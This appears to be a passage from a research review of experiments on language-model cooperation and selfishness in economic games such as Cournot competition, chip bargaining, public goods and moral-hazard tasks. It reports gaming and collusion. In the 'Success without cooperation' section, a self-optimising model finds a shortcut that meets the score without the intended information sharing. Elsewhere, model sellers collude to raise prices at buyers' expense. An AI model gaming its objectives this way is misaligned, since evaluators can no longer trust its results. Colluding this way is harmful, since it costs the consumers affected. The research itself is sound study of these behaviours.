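The weight θ (theta) measures how much an agent values the others' payoffs, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (as much as its own). The weight γ (gamma, unrelated to the measure of risk aversion) measures how much an agent dislikes acting differently from the others. Agents don't know each other's payoffs, so they estimate them by assuming the others are like themselves.

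The researchers infer these weights from the agents' choices. If γ is 0, an agent's best output satisfies 15 − 2*x* − *y* = θ*y*. So the agent that produced 4 while its rival produced 5 acted as if θ were 0.4, and when both produced 3.75, each acted as if θ were 1.

The weights change during the game. In the model, θ equals the fraction of rounds remaining, reduced further if the rival has produced too much or if the agents can see only total output. The weight γ rises when a rival overproduces and falls when the rival makes amends. When the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.625, the other retaliated by producing 5. After the first firm cut its output to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

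The rule for θ doesn't fit the researchers' own measurements. In a ten-round game, the rule limits θ to 0.6 in the fifth round and 0.2 in the ninth, but their estimates for those rounds are 1 and 0.6. Under the rule, cooperation declines from the start, but the agents increased their cooperation first.

A bigger problem is that a positive θ needn't mean concern for others, since a selfish firm would also cut its output if it expected its rival to respond by doing the same. Yao and colleagues base their fairness explanation on the agents' written reasoning, but in the longest passage they print, an agent keeps its bid low because its own profit has risen from 0.50 to 0.566 and could reach 0.90.

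The last rounds also suggest self-interest. One firm raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the tenth an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5. The estimated θ fell to 0. The 25-model study found the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so two separate studies suggest that these models cooperate only while it benefits them.

In larger groups, agents playing firms behaved erratically when they could see only the total output. This is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because a firm's payoff depends only on its own output and the total. The agents seem to need to compare themselves with individual rivals, whether out of fairness or to know whom to trust.

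### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

If the Cournot players are sellers with no costs, the price is 15 minus total output. Cooperation reduces total output from 10 to 7.5, which raises the price from 5 to 7.5 and the sellers' combined profit from 50 to about 56. Buyers lose much more than the sellers gain, because their surplus (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from 50 to about 28. A benchmark that counted only the players' payoffs would record this as an improvement in social welfare.

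Pricing experiments have found similar effects. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), model sellers that valued future profits raised prices by 36% in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. But high prices don't prove that sellers are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that sellers in a cartel must also respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. Yao and colleagues tested for this kind of response by forcing one firm to increase its output, and the other firm retaliated.

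### Bargaining against people and Bayesian agents

Comparisons with people help show whether a model is unusually selfish. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing a trade, for nine turns in total, and the other two could accept or decline.

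The researchers then replayed the games with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that estimates the other players' values and updates those estimates after every response. It proposes the trade that offers it the largest gain on average, allowing for the chance of rejection.

The Bayesian agents did best. In the simplest version, with two colours, they achieved 74% of the largest possible total gain. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The three groups also made different kinds of offers:

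| Players | Typical offer | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Similar numbers of chips on each side, usually at a gain to the proposer | Fairly often accepted |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Little gain to the proposer, sometimes as many as five chips for one | Usually accepted |
| Bayesian agents | Fewer chips than they asked for, always at a gain | Often rejected |

If models put their own payoff first, they should have bargained more like the Bayesian agents. Qian and colleagues suggest instead that training on cooperative conversations may have made the models accommodating, that the models may dislike unequal outcomes, or that they tend towards "risk-averse, passive responses". Risk aversion could explain why a model would accept a small gain in return for a better chance of agreement, but not why models made many offers that would have left them worse off. For example, a player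 who values red chips at 80 cents and offers three of them for four green ones is offering $2.40 of value for $2.00. The player loses 40 cents if someone accepts and gains nothing otherwise.

These offers may have been mistakes. When the researchers tried two newer but smaller models, GPT-o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither managed to make basic profitable trades. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash more elaborate prompts for the same game, and it outperformed people.

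In their experiment, 243 people each played three games, and in one they could let the model trade for them. When some players did so, those who traded for themselves gained 21.6% more, because the model proposed trades that benefited both sides. In the other two games, the model could only give advice or feedback, and people often changed its suggestions to fit what Zhu and colleagues call "risk-averse social norms". Caution had been a possible explanation for the models' play in this game in 2025, but in 2026 it was an explanation for how people played.

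Models can also take the larger share when the two sides' interests conflict more directly. In one negotiation in *PieArena* (2026), people got 39.7% of the combined gains and the model got the rest. In another, people got 53.8%, although the margin of error includes an equal split.

### Where "own payoff first" holds

Language models don't generally put their own payoff first, but many recent ones do in games with visible payoffs and no future rounds, especially when the prompt tells them to maximise their own total. The Gemini 3 models fit this description best, because they also cooperate when they can expect something in return. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini are selfish in games presented without a story, even when this loses them points, but much less selfish when there is a story.

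The larger Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models are the clearest exception, at least without a selfish instruction. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed almost nothing to a risk-free pool when Huynh and colleagues told it that only its own payoff mattered. Results for one model may also not hold in other games or for other versions in the same family. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most selfish model in GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, while Grok 4.20 contributed more than any other model to Huynh and colleagues' pool.

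Pairs of models succeeded 47% of the time in GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, where any pair that falls short of the best total counts as a failure. Selfish players would score 0. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a review that the 25-model study cites, so two people choosing independently would both cooperate only about 14% of the time. By that standard, the average model was unusually cooperative, though the people were playing plain games for money, while the models were given stories with stakes such as weapons or patients.

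## What makes models cooperate more or less?

How much a model cooperates depends on how the experiment is set up as well as on the model. Huang and colleagues varied the wording, roles and numbers in GAMA-Bench's games, mostly with GPT-3.5 and usually with a single run per setting.

### The same rules in other words

GPT-4 rewrote each prompt four times, and the researchers checked the new versions by hand. GPT-3.5's choices in the two social dilemmas were:

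| | Original wording | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's dilemma score, or percentage of costly dishes | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 57.0 | 18.5 |
| Tokens contributed to the public pot, out of 20 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 15.2 |

In five runs with the original wording, GPT-3.5 never ordered the costly dish more than 6.5% of the time, so the 57% is unlikely to be due to chance. The contributions are weaker evidence because they ranged from 10.9 to 14.9 tokens between runs even with the same wording.

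Rewriting a prompt can also change the rules by accident. In one version of the guessing game, the organiser calculates the median of the players' numbers, but the target is a fraction of their average. GPT-3.5 got its best score for that game with this version, but a similar slip in the diner's dilemma could have affected what the model ordered.

GPT-4o was sensitive to wording too. It ordered the costly dish between 3.5% and 23.5% of the time in five runs with the original prompt, and between 33.5% and 50% with the four rewritten ones. Its preference for the cheap dish therefore depended partly on how the original prompt described the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate varied much less, between 18% and 29%.

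Huang and colleagues mostly attribute GPT-4 Turbo's scores to caution, but they report no such tests for that model, so their explanation is based on one wording of each game.

### Reasoning and roles

The researchers also added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to GPT-3.5's prompts, or gave it a role to play:

| Added instruction | Costly dishes | Tokens contributed | Average guess in the two-thirds game |
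| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 11.8 | 34.6 |
| Think step by step | 82.5% | 8.8 | 24.9 |
| Cooperative and collaborative assistant | 0% | 13.5 | 31.0 |
| Selfish and greedy assistant | 17.5% | 12.5 | 85.5 |
| Mathematician | 47% | 14.9 | 28.6 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 went from almost always choosing the cheap dish to usually choosing the expensive one, which is the selfish choice. This change accounts for more than four-fifths of the 12-point gain in its overall score. Even with the prompting, it gave away 44% of its tokens in the public goods game, so it was not consistently selfish.

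The "selfish" role did not reduce GPT-3.5's contributions in the public goods game. The model gave slightly more than it did without a role, though the difference is well within the normal variation between runs. In the guessing game, where low numbers win, the same role led it to choose 85.5 on average. It may have associated greed with large numbers, which are generous contributions in the public goods game, instead of working out what a greedy player would do.

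The roles can't be ranked by selfishness, because the "mathematician" ordered the costly dish more often than the "selfish" assistant did but also contributed the most tokens.

Cooperation is not a stable trait of GPT-3.5, because it does not persist under changes that leave the payoffs alone and does not appear in both social dilemmas. A cooperation rate is better understood as a measurement of a model together with its prompt and settings. Even temperature matters here, as it did in the bar game. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 70B contributed 13.2 of its 20 tokens at temperature 0 and 1.3 at temperature 1.

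### Changing the numbers

A model that understands a social dilemma should respond when the payoffs change. GPT-3.5 failed this test in the public goods game, contributing similar amounts even when the pot returned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B did better:

| Multiplier | Returned to the giver per token | Change in the group's total per token | Share of tokens contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 4.6% |
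| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.2 | +1 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 0.4 | +3 | 17.1% |

Its contributions rose only when giving helped the group. In any single round, a selfish player should still have given nothing, because even at a multiplier of 4 a player lost 0.6 tokens for each token given. The increase may reflect concern for the group, but a higher multiplier also makes giving early a better gamble for a selfish player who hopes others will follow. To break even after giving 20 tokens, a player needs the others to respond with 80 more tokens at a multiplier of 2, but only 30 at a multiplier of 4.

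In the diner's dilemma, Llama seems to have responded mainly to the menu prices rather than to how much it would gain by ordering the costly dish. Huang and colleagues tried six sets of prices and enjoyment values, and the costly dish was the selfish choice in all of them. Llama ordered it 44.5% to 48.5% of the time when it cost up to 2.25 times as much as the cheap dish, and 31% to 40% of the time when it cost at least four times as much. The gain from switching to the costly dish doesn't explain this pattern. Llama ordered that dish 44.5% of the time in a setting where the gain was 0.5, the smallest tested, but 37.5% of the time in one where the gain was 2.2.

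Changing the numbers also helps to detect memorised answers. The two-thirds version of the guessing game is a textbook example, so its solution probably appears in training data. GPT-4o chose 5.1 on average in that version, close to the equilibrium of 0. When the target was four-thirds of the average and everyone should have chosen 100, it chose about 46, well below the older GPT-3.5's choice. GPT-4o also did well with less familiar fractions such as one-sixth, so it hadn't merely memorised one answer, but it may have learned that low numbers win this kind of game.

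The effect of the announced final round is harder to assess, because Huang and colleagues left other game lengths for future work. The announcement doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 contributed more as the end approached, or why Gemini 1.5 Pro contributed nothing in any round.

### Making cooperation pay

If the rules reward cooperation, even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas:

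- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and the other player gets nothing.
- In a public goods game with three players, the organiser multiplies contributions by 1.5. Everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a rival by 1 always beats matching them, which drives both prices down to 2.
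- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Both earn 10 if they cooperate, but a partner who keeps everything earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They paired the models in every combination and told each to maximise its own points. They replaced the names of the choices with neutral labels to make models less likely to recognise a famous game.

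With no support for cooperation, the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time. So although reasoning made GPT-3.5 more selfish, newer models don't need to reason at length to defect. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

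The four mechanisms work as follows. With *repetition*, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and can see the last three rounds. With *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. A *mediator* is a program that plays for any player who hands it their decision. Under a *contract*, players pay each other depending on what they do.

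The next table gives the average payoffs on a scale from 0%, the payoff when everyone defects, to 100%, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
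| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Repetition encourages cooperation because a betrayed partner can retaliate in later rounds. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma faces a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects forever. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns 2 points per round, or 10 on average. Betraying at once earns 3 points in the first round and about 4 in later rounds, or about 7 in total. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

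A good mediator cooperates on behalf of all players if they all delegate to it, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who did. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. A contract could instead require a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector would then have 1 point and the cooperator 2, so each player would score higher by cooperating, whatever the other did.

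The models had to design these mediators and contracts themselves, then vote on the proposals. Most proposals were competent, and in the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, so contracts did better than mediators on average.

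Contracts can also shift payoffs between players, which the average payoff doesn't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had cooperated, although its results varied widely.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so selfish players can cooperate under these mechanisms but won't necessarily do so.

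The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more points became more common. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out and the average fell to 2%. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, it rose to 99% or 100%, because models that failed to cooperate earned less. The mechanisms made the models cooperate but not less selfish: when GPT-5.2 classified their written reasons for cooperating, concern for their own payoff was among the most common.

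### When partners keep changing

Cooperation, measured as a share of the possible gain, fell from 59% to 32% when players met a new partner every round. It fell further, to 23%, when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

The models made little use of the extra information, although in theory it should help players judge each other fairly. A player who defects against a known cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who sees only that move. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

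They also responded the wrong way when the game was likely to last longer. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% reduced the gain from 54% to 32%, although a selfish player should care more about its reputation when it has more games left to play. People may handle such situations better, since Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than when dealing with the same person.

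Players could still coordinate when they changed partners, however. In a stag hunt that the researchers used for comparison, they averaged 3.7 points in a single round and almost the maximum of 5 when they changed partners but could see records. A player in a stag hunt has no reason to betray a partner who cooperates, whereas cooperation with new partners broke down when players could gain by such a betrayal.

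### Paying to help someone else

In all these games, each player's choice directly affects the others' payoffs. Helping can also take several steps, any of which may fail. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied a case in which one agent pays for information that only another agent can use. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard in teams. People who bear the full cost of their effort but receive only part of the benefit tend to do too little.

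In the basic game, two agents each have a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. An agent can't check its own list. It can pay 0.10 to learn the other agent's unsafe option and then post a warning, but it gives up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. Finally, each agent should choose the most valuable safe option on its list. The score for the pair is

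0.35 × *L* + 0.15 × *F* + 0.50 × *T* − 0.10 × *Q*.

*L* is the share of agents who answered their own question correctly, *F* is the share who made the right final choice, and *Q* is the share who paid for a query. *T* is 1 if both final choices were right and 0 otherwise. The formula gives these results:

| What both agents do | Team succeeds? | Agents help each other? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
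| Query, warn and choose correctly | Yes | Yes | 0.55 |
| Answer their own questions and choose wrongly | No | No | 0.35 |
| Query, but choose wrongly | No | They try | −0.10 |
| Answer their own questions and still choose correctly | Yes | No | 1.00 |

Malenfant first tested whether models respond to incentives. A scripted partner ensured that a query would lead to success, while the model's share of the team's reward varied. Querying raised the model's own payoff only if its share was above 0.35 plus the cost of the query, or 0.45 at the usual cost. Querying benefited the team even at lower shares.

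OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly at this threshold, with an average error of 0.013 in the share. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hardly responded, and queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3% of such decisions. Both Claude models had correctly identified the higher-paying choice every time, so these weren't arithmetic mistakes. In some of their written reasons, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

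Yet Fable 5 queried only 26.7% of the time in the full game at the usual cost, with no scripted partner. It may help mainly when it can count on its help being used. Researchers who used only one of these set-ups would have concluded that Fable 5 was either highly cooperative or mostly self-interested.

### Success without cooperation

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and rewrites its own instructions, to raise the pair's score. The objective is social because the score covers both agents. With the new instructions, team success for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

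The model had found a shortcut that let the agents succeed together without helping each other. In the original version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The prompts never mentioned this, but the model inferred it from the scores of past attempts, and the new instructions told each agent to choose the second-highest option.

Team success and cooperation therefore moved in opposite directions, and total welfare moved with success. By the study's formula, the shortcut scored at least 0.65, even if the agents earned nothing from their own questions, while perfect cooperation would have scored 0.55. An observer who cared only about total welfare should have preferred the shortcut, as long as the pattern held.

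Success with the same instructions fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, and to 0% when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Opus 4.8. All three achieved 100% success in the original game, but only the set that made the model query every time still worked after the changes.

Malenfant designed an alternative called CREDIT to encourage real information sharing. It trains on sets of games that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no fixed rule can solve them all. It also gives credit for a query only if the result is better than it would have been without one. Muse Spark 1.1 then queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

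CREDIT did, however, lower welfare in the version where the lowest-valued option was unsafe. Before any optimisation, Opus 4.8 already made every final choice correctly in this version with almost no queries. After CREDIT, it queried every time and succeeded just as often. This increased cooperation, but the unnecessary queries reduced its score from at least 0.65 to 0.55.

Models can also use the cooperative mechanism and still fail. Google's small Gemma 2 2B queried 77.8% of the time, but it rarely passed the information on usefully, and its teams never succeeded.

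### When prosocial agents do better

Contracts were the most effective mechanism in CoopEval, but they can reward only what someone can verify. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026; a different team from GAMA-Bench's) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it may be impossible to verify whether they work hard. The paper proves that under certain conditions no set of rules can solve this problem if the agents are self-interested, but sufficiently prosocial agents can solve it.

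A prosocial agent in this theory maximises

own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff,

where λ (lambda) is 0 for a self-interested agent. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and raises the total by 1, so an agent cooperates if λ is above 1.

The theorem concerns rules that can't distinguish between some situations that call for different actions. Its main condition is that, whatever rules the designer chooses, there is a positive probability of a situation in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested players. Under these conditions, even the players' best equilibrium falls short of the highest total payoff on average, by at least some fixed positive amount, whatever the rules.

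This follows almost directly from the condition. If the best outcome isn't an equilibrium in some situation, any equilibrium there must be worse. Because the model has finitely many situations and actions, there is a smallest possible shortfall, and that is the fixed amount. The main question is therefore how often the condition holds. It fails if a contract can cover everything that matters, or if it can provide for large enough payments that depend on the right outcome.

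The case for prosocial agents requires all agents to have the same, sufficiently large λ. As λ grows, the game approaches one in which everyone wants only to maximise the total payoff, so in a social dilemma the outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium. The paper also argues that when defection is a dominant choice, each agent can get a higher payoff for itself than in the best equilibrium among self-interested agents.

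Its definition of a social dilemma requires cooperation to raise the total payoff whatever the other players do. This excludes stag hunts in which hunting the stag alone lowers the total, such as the one in Bruttel and colleagues' experiment. Prosocial agents can still fail to cooperate in these games if they doubt that the others will.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Contracts could depend on whether players cooperated but not on their effort. The average percentages of games that reached the best total were:

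| | Told to maximise own payoff | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced contract | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
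| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

The results for selfish agents loosely fit the theory. With enforced contracts, they cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas but reached the best total in only about 40%, because they saved on effort, a hidden choice that the contract couldn't cover. Without the hidden choice, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The fit is loose because the theorem is about situations that the rules can't distinguish, while the experiment hid the players' actions.

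The right-hand column is weak evidence about the models' own values, because the models were following an instruction. The middle column is more informative, because nobody had told the models to be selfish. Without a contract, four of the five still almost never reached the best total in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o reached it in 44% of games. When the researchers estimated λ from the simpler games without hidden effort, GPT-4o's value was about 4 and the others' were close to 0.

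But the same models reached the best total 88.7% of the time after discussing and voting on a contract that nobody would enforce. The contract changes no payoffs, so a purely selfish player should ignore it. Much of the selfish play in games without communication may therefore occur because the models can't talk to each other, at least for models that aren't told to maximise their own payoff.

In a second experiment, groups of five agents fished from a shared pond that refilled each month. Groups with five prosocial agents caught about 120 units more in total than groups with none. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 units. Enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 when the pond refilled at a fixed rate, because the agents set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain and rarely revised them. This caution was hardly risk aversion, since the agents could have calculated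 a safe limit.

Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. In the fishing experiment, even one selfish agent could cause the pond to collapse, and a lone selfish agent gained more than the others. The advantage of prosocial agents therefore depends on who else is playing. Huang, Tharas and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before agreeing to work together.
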